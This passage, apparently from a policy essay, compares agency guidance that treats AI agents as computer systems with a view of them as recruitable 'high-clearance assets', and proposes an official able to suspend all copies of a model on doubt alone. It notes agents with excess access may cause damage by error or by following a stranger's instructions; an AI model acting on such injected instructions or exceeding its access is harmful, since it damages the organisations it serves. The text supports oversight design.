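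The five countries' agencies treat agents as computer systems. They advise organisations to manage agents within existing cyber security frameworks and warn that rules designed for people do not always work for them. In ASIS International's *The Authority Gap*, security practitioners instead recommend treating agents as "high-clearance assets" that an adversary might recruit. This comparison is useful if it leads an operator to log what agents do, but it misleads her if she looks mainly for treachery, because an agent with too much access can do the same damage by making a mistake or following a stranger's instructions.

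Cyber security practice already covers permissions, keys and logs. Personnel security can add a named official who can suspend someone on a doubt alone, as Sam Nolan's certifying official can. An agency could let one official suspend every copy of a model without first having to show that the model meant harm. The official would also need a way to keep the work going without the model, or he would hesitate to suspend it, as a short-staffed commander would hesitate to suspend one of his people.
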